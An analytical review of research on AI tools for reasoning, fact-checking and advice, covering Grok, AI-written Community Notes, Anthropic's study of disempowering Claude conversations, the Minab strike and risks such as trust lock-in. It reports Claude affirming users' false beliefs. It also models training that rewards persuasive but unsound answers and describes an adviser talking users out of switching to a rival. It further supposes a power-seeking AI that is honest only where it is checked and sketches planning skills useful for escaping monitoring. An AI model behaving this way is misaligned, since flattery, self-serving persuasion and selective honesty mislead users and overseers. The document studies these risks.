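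A chatbot that only asks questions has fewer chances to flatter people or push them towards a conclusion. Forethought's reflection coach is based on this idea, and Google DeepMind has tested a similar approach. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a controversial policy, such as live facial recognition by police. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

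An AI judge then scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. Writing alone made no clear difference. Nearly all the benefit came in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

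This is better evidence of reflection than satisfaction ratings, because it measures what people did afterwards in conversation with others. But Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, to ask the questions and score the discussions, so people may have scored higher for picking up its way of talking. They compared its scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, and both checks supported the scores.

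Most of the self-reported changes were temporary. Before the discussion, those who had talked to the AI said they understood their opponents' reasons better, but afterwards the groups were similar on most measures. Total opinion change was also almost identical across the groups, ranging from 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The AI mainly made people reconsider earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% of those who talked to the AI had changed their rating, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video.

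Unlike talking to the AI, writing alone made people less confident that they understood the policy, probably because they tried to explain it and found that they couldn't. The AI had no web access and told users to look up facts for themselves, so its users probably hadn't learned much more about the policy. The friendly conversation may have kept them from making the useful discovery that they didn't understand it well. But people who wrote alone also ended up with more extreme opinions than those who watched the video, and the AI's users did not.

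So questions from an AI can lead to somewhat better discussion, at least for an hour or so. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI asked questions than when it explained. But it is hard to get people to choose such a tool, since those who had a questions-only model in Ming's forecasting pilot were very dissatisfied with it.

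### What the studies measure instead of moral progress

Researchers have no agreed standard of moral progress, so they measure things that should accompany better reflection. Any of these can improve while moral judgement gets worse.

Considering more views usually helps, but a person may list opposing arguments just to dismiss them. Some views also deserve less attention than they get. A British voter in 1790 who had heard only from abolitionists would have become more balanced by listening to slave-owning planters, but might have ended up further from the truth.

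Consistency has a similar problem. Someone who thinks cruelty to dogs is wrong but cruelty to pigs is acceptable holds views that are hard to reconcile. If an AI adviser pointed this out, the person could resolve it by starting to care about pigs or by no longer caring about dogs, and a test of consistency would give both changes the same score.

Later endorsement, the goal of Forethought's personal advisers, seems more demanding. But the person who endorses a change has already undergone it. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study kept their new judgements for two weeks, whether the chatbot had made them stricter or more lenient. If lasting acceptance were enough, changes in either direction would count as progress.

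*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI's influence with that of a process people already trust, the deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models, most of them about policies that earlier polls had covered. Across 65 proposals, those that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern.

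People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policies are right, but it is only a proxy. The chats and the polls could move opinion in the same direction for different reasons, and participants in a deliberative poll can reach the wrong answer. Opinions also became less spread out after the polls but slightly more spread out after the chats, although the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group. More than half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and talking to a chatbot is an unusual kind of evidence on that subject. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to score well on the test.

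Researchers could at least test which proxies fail to distinguish reflection from manipulation. They could randomly assign people either an honest reflection partner or one secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular moral view, then score both groups in the same way. A proxy would fail if the steered group scored just as well on it.

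## What studies of AI in everyday and official use show

In most experiments, researchers decide who gets AI advice and on what topic, whereas in ordinary life people choose when to ask an AI system and whether to act on its answer. Studies of everyday use can show whether the benefits and harms seen in experiments also occur among people who were not recruited, and whether institutions use these tools at all.

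### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

On X, anyone can reply to a post, tag Grok, the platform's AI system, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers in public within seconds. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. About 18% were requests to verify a claim, and another 37% were requests for information. Most users (77%) called on Grok only once, and its answers rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

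Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected nearly 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok and a rival system, Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both systems rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and groups of volunteers have done in other studies.

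AI fact-checking may not give people a shared set of facts if each party trusts a different system. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when people knew which system had produced a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's, though not to Perplexity's.

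Accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same posts. In an early version of the study, Grok's ratings matched the professionals' 54.5% of the time on 100 posts, while the professionals matched each other 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the professionals, based on 188 posts. In the newer figures, Grok disagreed with the professionals only slightly more often than they disagreed with each other. That doesn't make it reliable, since the posts were evidently hard enough to divide experts.

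Wack and Warren also examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026 and that it clearly judged true or false. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. Only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked about carried a visible Community Note, and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes can't help people who doubt a true one. A chatbot can tell them that the post is accurate, which may be as useful as correcting a false one. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so the reader had little to check.

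During the 2026 war in the Middle East, people asked Grok whether pictures of the fighting were genuine. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit in which four leading chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

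### How AI-written notes reach readers

Unlike a chatbot's reply, a Community Note has to win over human raters with different politics before the public sees it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who run the programme at X, explain how AI systems take part. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinion. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends mainly on its record:

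hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

If raters find 15 of its last 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 80, its hit rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, it can submit 500.

X itself runs the largest AI writer, which produced 52% of all visible notes in June 2026. It predicts which posts could get a successful note, drafts notes with two versions of Grok, and discards drafts that other models predict raters will reject. It checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time. X's writer proposed 41% of all notes but used only 22% of the ratings.

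The number of notes that X displays each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined in September 2025. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Without the AI, people might have written notes on some of these posts anyway, though more slowly, and perhaps left the others without one.

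X's AI note writer learns from what people have found helpful, so the system selects for broad approval at every stage. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined.

A false AI-written note can also spread before human raters have finished checking it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note in which an AI writer wrongly claimed that a television clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, and only some users could see it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Raters did block other AI-written notes, including one based on the mistaken assumption that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021.

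Comparisons with human writers give conflicting results. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared their own AI writer with people who wrote about the same posts, and X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the people's. The results probably differ largely because of which posts each group wrote about, and when. AI writers see only posts that users have already flagged, which are more likely to need a note, while people can write about any post. When both wrote about the same posts, people usually wrote first, and their notes received nearly twice as many ratings on average.

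Li and Bakker therefore also compared ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. In this comparison, the AI's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all tended to prefer them, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The AI's notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

In February 2026 X began to combine human and AI note-writing, with Grok drafting a note and contributors suggesting changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. People's suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But fewer of these notes reached the public than notes by people or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers took part. AI has made notes easier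 to write, but X still needs people to judge them, and most notes never get enough ratings to be classed as helpful or unhelpful.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

While fact-checking concerns what people believe about public events, AI conversations about private life can also affect what people value and do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or moves their value judgements or actions away from the values they really hold.

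A conversation rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. Software first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when the scale has only four levels.

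| Possible distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for software development. At the rate of severe cases for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them.

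Claude usually agreed emphatically with a false belief the user already held, such as that colleagues were conspiring against them. It seldom invented the belief. Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users had sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written, then come back to say they regretted it.

In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for harm, according to Anthropic. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or sent messages that weren't really theirs. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. This fits the laboratory finding that people like flattering advice, and it means that some of the worst cases don't show up in user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also found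 that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

The proportion of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. People may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters, or different users may have started giving ratings.

The study's definition of harm doesn't suit moral reflection well. Suppose a man asks Claude how to make his adult sister obey him, and Claude persuades him that she has the right to run her own life. If obedience within the family is one of his deepest values, the conversation would count as disempowering because it moved him away from that value. A definition based on people's existing values protects them from manipulation, but it makes no exception for values that needed to change.

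### Losing the skill to work without AI

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that people who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. Some of the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

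If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed growths they would previously have caught in about 6 of every 100 people. But nobody assigned patients to the groups at random, and the detection rate with AI switched on was about 25%, also lower than before, so something else may have changed, such as which patients came to the clinics. The study is a reason for concern about lost skill, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

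Students who use AI may never develop a skill. Education Week reported in November 2026 on a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

An official who receives a finished briefing from an AI is more like the student whose work AI has done. The official may not need to learn anything, because the aim is a good decision. Losing a skill that a machine performs reliably may not matter, but it does if someone still has to notice the machine's mistakes. A forecasting unit could help its analysts keep their skill by having them write down their own estimates on some questions before they see the AI's.

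### Governments and companies

Many institutions use AI, but general usage figures are weak evidence of how much it influences important decisions. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it daily at work in the third quarter of that year. Neither figure distinguishes using AI to draft emails from using it to choose a strategy.

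In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation on cosmetic procedures, and said the tool sorted them into nearly the same themes as officials did. The same year, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, and his office had to explain that he didn't give chatbots sensitive information.

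In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects governments to fall behind in using AI advisers because of data privacy concerns and procurement rules. He adds that decision-makers may underrate AI advisers or lack the time to learn which ones deserve trust. Mistakes by early users also make others cautious. The consultancy Deloitte used AI to help produce a report for the Australian government that contained invented references, and in October 2025 it agreed to refund part of its fee.

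Accuracy alone may not overcome this resistance. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that its forecasts were more accurate than the agencies' written reports, although readers had to estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The agencies closed the market anyway. An AI forecaster that matches the best humans could also be dropped if no one's job depends on consulting it.

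### The school strike in Minab

Armed forces have adopted AI faster. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, and they may have prepared some in advance, but such a pace leaves little time to question any single target.

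One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, which Newsweek described in November, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

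By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so it was not publicly known whether Maven had suggested the school as a target, how carefully anyone had checked the target, or whether Claude was involved at all. The explanations in the press call for different remedies. If the main fault was an old record that listed the building as military, officers working without AI might have made the same mistake, and a tool that flagged the record's age might have prevented it. If commanders trusted the system over people who raised doubts, a more accurate system would reduce the danger, but commanders would still need to listen to objections.

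Amodei points out that a human makes the final decision, but that human may still rely heavily on the machine. An officer who approves every suggestion formally makes the decision but adds no protection. Investigators could learn more from how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions, how long they spent on each one, and whether they rejected the right ones.

### Who chooses to use AI

Even complete records of what people did with AI wouldn't show what they would have done without it. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm in conversations with vulnerable users, such as people in a crisis. Claude may have made their situation worse, or some may already have held distorted beliefs when they came to it. Without Claude, some might have asked a friend who agreed with them just as readily, and others might have asked nobody and recovered sooner.

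The same difficulty affects studies of institutions. Suppose well-run ministries make a serious mistake in 5% of their decisions and badly run ones in 10%, and only the well-run ones adopt an AI adviser. Even if the adviser has no effect, its users will make serious mistakes half as often as other ministries. If badly run ministries adopt it first, a useful adviser could appear to cause mistakes. Introducing the adviser to departments in a random order would allow a fair comparison for common decisions, but not for rare ones such as whether to go to war.

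### Relying too little or too much

MacAskill's guess that society will rely on AI advice too little is hard to test, because relying on it too little and relying on it too much happen together. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with a chatbot's help and could check its answers. Some checked every time because they wrongly thought the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if its manner was warm rather than neutral.

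The harm each mistake does also matters, along with the number of mistakes. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and an official follows it in half of them without being able to tell good advice from bad. On average the official ignores 40 pieces of good advice and follows 10 pieces of bad advice, so relying too little is four times as common as relying too much. But if following bad advice does ten times as much harm as ignoring good advice, relying too much does more harm overall.

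Most of the evidence of over-reliance comes from individuals, many of them asking about their own lives, where AI is easy to reach and nobody reviews its advice. MacAskill is mainly concerned with governments facing the large decisions of an intelligence explosion. He expects them to neglect good advice, and the closure of the intelligence agencies' prediction market fits that expectation. Maven does not fit it, because whatever happened in Minab, the US military used AI on a huge scale to gain an advantage in speed over an enemy.

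States and companies racing to build powerful AI are under similar pressure. They may adopt AI advisers quickly and check them too little, especially if the advice is to keep going. MacAskill's guess is more convincing for questions where competition doesn't force quick decisions, such as what rights to give digital minds. A government could ignore good advice on those questions for years without any obvious loss.

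## How the same tools could cause harm

Relying too much on AI is most dangerous when the tool is wrong in ways the user can't see. But a tool that works exactly as its makers intended can also do harm if the person using it wants something harmful.

### Helping people who mean harm

Accurate forecasts are as useful for planning a coup as for preventing one. Forethought calls its forecasting and scenario tools "double-edged swords" because people could use them to plan ways to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. Negotiation tools may be even riskier. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought proposes AI systems that would find deals, settle disputes and check that people keep their promises, but accepts that confidential versions could help people fix prices, run crime rings and stage coups.

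Such tools would suit plotters, who have trouble trusting each other. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each one who hears about it has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A confidential AI intermediary could sound out each officer without naming the others, so a potential informer would have much less to report. If this cut each officer's chance of reporting the plot to 1%, the chance that nobody reports it would rise to 82%.

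Qureshi replies that most harmful decisions are mistakes, so tools that reduce mistakes should prevent more harm than they cause, and that wide access would stop any one group from getting too far ahead. But even a few malicious people could outweigh the benefits if they could do enough harm. Suppose 1,000 people get a tool, and ten of them would do anything for power. The tool stops a tenth of the other 990 from each making a mistake that would have done 1 unit of harm, which prevents 99 units in total. It also raises the chance that each of the ten seizes power by 5 percentage points. If a successful power grab does 100 units of harm, the tool adds 50 units of expected harm, which is less than it prevents. If a power grab does 1,000 units, the tool adds 500, which is far more than it prevents.

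Some mistakes are also good for the rest of the world. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 316 episodes since 1800 in which a country became more democratic. Rulers' own errors probably contributed to 67% to 85% of cases, depending on how democratization is defined. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity and lost a referendum. The paper's 2017 version links such errors to overconfidence and the illusion of control, two of the biases that a good forecasting tool should correct.

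If an AI system had told Pinochet that he would lose the vote, he would have had reason to rig or cancel it. Giving his opponents the same forecast wouldn't have changed that, so wide access is no remedy here. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and fell from power. His case is harder to judge, because a good forecast might have saved about 900 lives but also prolonged a dictatorship. Treisman looked only at cases where democracy emerged, so his figures don't show how often rulers' mistakes made things worse. Still, they show that better information for autocrats could do harm even if Qureshi is right about mistakes in general.

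Access may not stay equal either. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users will get the best ones. Forethought hopes that people will find it harder to exploit each other's ignorance when many of them have similar analyses. That is plausible only if extra computing brings small gains. Researchers could track the gap in accuracy between the best private forecasts and the best free ones, since a growing gap would show that access was becoming less equal.

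### Misuse that has already happened

The known cases mostly involve ordinary chatbots and propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a group of fake journalists run from Iran and a fake research centre run from Russia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the centre claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for and did much of its research in good faith. The operators, meanwhile, used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. A provenance tool that traced the centre's articles to their sources would have found real research, and might have rated it highly.

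Cheaper analysis of public information would also make it easier to monitor people on social media. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI banned a user, possibly in China, who wanted help planning a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client.

Developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several AI models in one campaign, so a refusal may only send them to another model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence the American debate about AI.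 DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) points out that it is still uncertain whether foreign campaigns like these change public opinion, even though AI can make them larger and better.

### Training that rewards persuasion

Epistemic misalignment needs no bad intentions. It means that a tool seems to improve its users' reasoning but steers it away from the truth in ways they can't detect. Imagine a company that trains an AI adviser on moral questions:

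1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one that helped them more.
2. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the company trains a second AI system, the judge, to predict these choices.
3. The adviser writes many answers to each question, and the company trains it to write more like those the judge prefers.
4. The improved adviser becomes the judge for the next round.

Suppose 60% of the first adviser's answers are sound and 40% are polished but unsound. People slightly prefer polish, so the first round of training multiplies the odds of an unsound answer by 1.1. If the judge's preference never changed, each later round would also multiply the odds by 1.1. However, an adviser that has learned to write polished answers may prefer them more strongly when it judges. In the right-hand column, the multiplier rises to 1.1² in the second round, 1.1³ in the third, and so on.

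| Round | Unsound answers if the bias stays the same | Unsound answers if each judge is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 45% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 54% |
| 4 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 52% | 74% |

The judges would approve of more answers in every round, so the company would think the adviser was improving.

If each judge had half the bias of the one before, the share of unsound answers would level off below 45% instead of continuing to grow like this. The outcome depends on whether each judge is more accurate than its predecessor, and models' preference for their own output is a reason to worry that it won't be.

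Forethought expects trouble when developers try to make a tool excellent at something they can't score. It thinks most tools can become fairly useful before that point, because existing models already make generally sensible judgements. The danger is greatest in philosophy, where an unnoticed error could lead people to give control of the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat conscious ones.

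Developers could look for epistemic misalignment by asking the system questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy on those questions stays flat, the system is probably learning to please the judge. But this test has a serious gap, because an AI system that sought power could answer honestly wherever people could check and mislead them everywhere else.

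### An early tool that nobody replaces

Even a mediocre tool can keep its users for a long time if it is released first, because people use tools they trust, and wide use builds that trust. Forethought calls this trust lock-in. The company behind an early tool also has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and criticise its rivals.

Suppose a better adviser appears, and each year 20% of the old one's remaining users consider switching. If they all switched, 33% of the original users would remain after five years. But if they first asked the old adviser about the new one, and it persuaded three quarters of them to stay, only 5% would leave each year and 77% would remain after five years.

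Early tools also affect what people want from later ones. If the first popular fact-checker gives confident one-line verdicts, a more careful rival may seem evasive, and other companies will copy whatever sells.

Forethought doesn't conclude that developers should wait. Some tool will come first in any case, and it could be worse if the people who worry about trust lock-in leave others to build it. Forethought thinks this is particularly urgent for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one still takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once AI can do most of the development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong one.

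People sometimes abandon an early leader. AltaVista was one of the most popular search engines of the late 1990s, but it lost most of its users to Google within a few years. Searchers could see almost at once which results were more useful. Someone who asks for advice about the rights of digital minds can't make that comparison, so trust lock-in is more likely. Independent testers could detect it by asking each tool to compare itself with its rivals, checking its answers against their own test results, and seeing whether users leave when a better free tool appears.

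### Making AI systems more capable of harm

Work on reasoning tools could also improve abilities that make AI systems dangerous, though the risk differs greatly between tools. A fact-checker looks for evidence about a claim and gives a verdict, without having to choose a course of action. A strategic planner has to predict how people will react to each possible move, search through long sequences of moves, and pick the sequence most likely to achieve a goal. An AI system trying to escape human control would need the same skills.

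Qureshi thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools that use planning or persuasion. Forecasting is somewhere in between, because planners need forecasts, and Qureshi accepts that better forecasting might make AI systems more dangerous planners. Qureshi also replies that such projects add very little to the billions of dollars already going into AI.

That reply is only partly convincing. Supporters of AI for epistemics say a small effort can bring a neglected tool forward by months. If this is true of strategic advice, a small effort could bring dangerous planning forward by months too. For example, if researchers published thousands of strategies with expert ratings, any developer could use them to train a model for any purpose.

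Before publishing such a dataset, researchers could train one copy of a model on it and leave another copy alone. If the trained copy were better than the other at evading human monitoring in tests, they would have direct evidence of spillover and could keep the data private.

### Binding agreements made too soon

Tools that make promises binding could prevent some wars, but they would also make threats more credible. Suppose two states claim the same island, and each can set up an automated system that will attack unless the other withdraws. Whichever state does this first forces its rival to choose between withdrawing and fighting, so both hurry. If both systems start at about the same time, and neither government can switch its own off or order a withdrawal, the systems will start a war that neither government wanted.

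A fair and peaceful agreement can also come too early. Suppose governments have a plan for the rights of digital minds that is 60% likely to be right, and twenty years of reflection would give them one that is 90% likely to be right. If they bind themselves permanently now, their chance of success is 60%. If they wait, it is 90% multiplied by the probability that they will still be willing to cooperate in twenty years. Waiting is better only if that probability is above two thirds. In a tense world it might not be, so governments may have a good reason to sign before they have reflected enough to choose well.

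They could avoid this dilemma by agreeing only to keep the question open, or by setting the treaty to expire, as MacAskill suggests for major new laws. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", AI systems that would predict how a constitution or treaty will work, look for ways to abuse it, and suggest safer wording. Forethought admits that people planning a coup could use the same systems to find weaknesses, and thinks the answer is to make the systems widely available.

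The clearest warning sign would be a permanent agreement, enforceable by AI, on a question that still divides well-informed people. Another would be governments starting to sign such agreements within days of an AI proposing them.

### Whether reasoning improves or decays on its own

In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought argues that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. People who reason well find it easier to recognise tools and information that will help them reason better, while people who reason badly may reject the help they need. Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement and cults as an example of decay. Cults often make their members cut off friends and relatives who ask questions, and Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

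AI adds a new form of feedback because developers train new models partly on text from older models. Both errors and accuracy in the early models can therefore carry over to later ones.

Forethought admits that other forces push back. Good standards take effort to maintain, and people neglect them when everything seems to be going well. Large-scale deception needs accomplices and tends to provoke opposition. Liars adapt by becoming subtler when others learn to catch them, and people who have lost trust in one source find new ways to check claims. Tools also can't remove all uncertainty, and propaganda can't make people believe just anything. But Forethought expects AI to weaken some of these forces, because automated workers can cheaply keep pushing in one direction while people and institutions still adapt at human speed.

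The argument depends on whether feedback widens gaps in reasoning faster than correction narrows them. Nobody has measured either rate, but suppose people reason slightly better or worse than usual, and that each year feedback widens this gap by 20% of its size while correction narrows it by 25%. After ten years, about 60% of the gap will be left. If AI raises the feedback to 40% and correction stays the same, the gap will grow to about four times its original size over the same period.

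The historical examples are weak evidence because Forethought chose cases where feedback clearly determined the outcome. Most cults stay small, and most societies reason neither very well nor very badly. AI may also help correct errors faster, for instance by writing context notes.

Forethought suspects runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement, since people could drift into closed information bubbles before governments respond. But it thinks some tools favour honest people, because a false trail of sources is hard to create. The example of the Russian research centre suggests that an operator can get around this difficulty by paying honest people to do real research.

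### Comparing the tools

The ratings below are judgements that partly follow Forethought, which considers trust lock-in the main danger of misinformation trackers and epistemic misalignment the main danger of automated philosophy.

| Tool | Misuse | Epistemic misalignment | Trust lock-in | Spillover | Premature commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking and context notes | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low |
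| Reliability and provenance tracing | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Forecasting | Medium | Low, except for distant events | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Scenario planning | High | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Personal advisers and reflection coaches | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Automated macrostrategy and philosophy | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Negotiation and commitment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
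| Confidential verification | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Fact-checking tools look safest but contribute least to moral reflection. AI advisers and automated philosophy could contribute much more, but their errors would be the hardest to notice. Planning and negotiation tools might do the most to prevent war, and they would also be among the most useful to someone seeking power.

### Safeguards

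Forethought's main protection against trust lock-in is to make tools auditable, so that outsiders can inspect how they work. It thinks this is probably essential for reliability tracking, because people with poor ratings will dispute them. An audit can show that a system followed its stated method, but not that the method leads to the right moral answer.

Auditing also conflicts with confidentiality. Rivals will tell an AI mediator their secrets only if outsiders can't see them, but the same privacy would protect a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers how to adapt existing remedies for collusion, such as penalties and leniency for whistleblowers, to groups of AI agents. It also warns that investigators may not be able to tell which agent was responsible, that people can easily copy or alter agents, and that harmful collusion can look like useful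 cooperation.

Confidential technology could also expose abuses of power. Forethought proposes AI systems that would compare an institution's private records with its public claims and report only the discrepancies. These systems would make it harder for officials to hide a plot or a scandal. Forethought cites the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. It warns that discrepancies would be much harder to find if the institution falsified its records.

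A tool's builders can shape it to suit themselves through many small decisions about design, price and access. A company might even use its own profits as a training signal without noticing how this biases the advice. Forethought would prefer well-funded builders whose incentives fit the public interest, but admits that these may be hard to find. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives publish independent ratings of large companies' tools. Ratings cost less than building a rival tool, but raters don't have a set of known correct answers to moral questions either. The first popular rating organisation could also benefit from trust lock-in, so it would be safer to have several.

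None of these safeguards does much about spillover, which depends mainly on what developers choose to build and publish. Forethought says it has no clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment. Developers could use their own forecasting tools to predict whether further work would do more harm than good, and stop if it would. That might prevent some misuse, but if the tools' judgement was already distorted, their predictions would be too.

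## Whether extra effort would change the outcome

Extra work on a tool that does more good than harm is still wasted if the world would have got the tool just as soon without that work. The work also has to move protective abilities ahead of dangerous ones. Suppose AI that can design a new weapon will arrive in 18 months, and a verification tool that could support a treaty against the weapon will arrive in 20. Work that brings the tool forward by three months makes it arrive before the weapon. But if the same work also brings the weapon forward by two months, the weapon still comes first, and everyone has less time to prepare for it.

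### Understanding and building

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden counts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding. He counts coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as building.

A team designing a faster chip can test its designs quickly, model them precisely, work mostly within one specialism and ignore politics. An analyst judging whether restricting chip exports would make war more likely can't do any of these things, so Finnveden thinks some methods would help one kind of work much more than the other.

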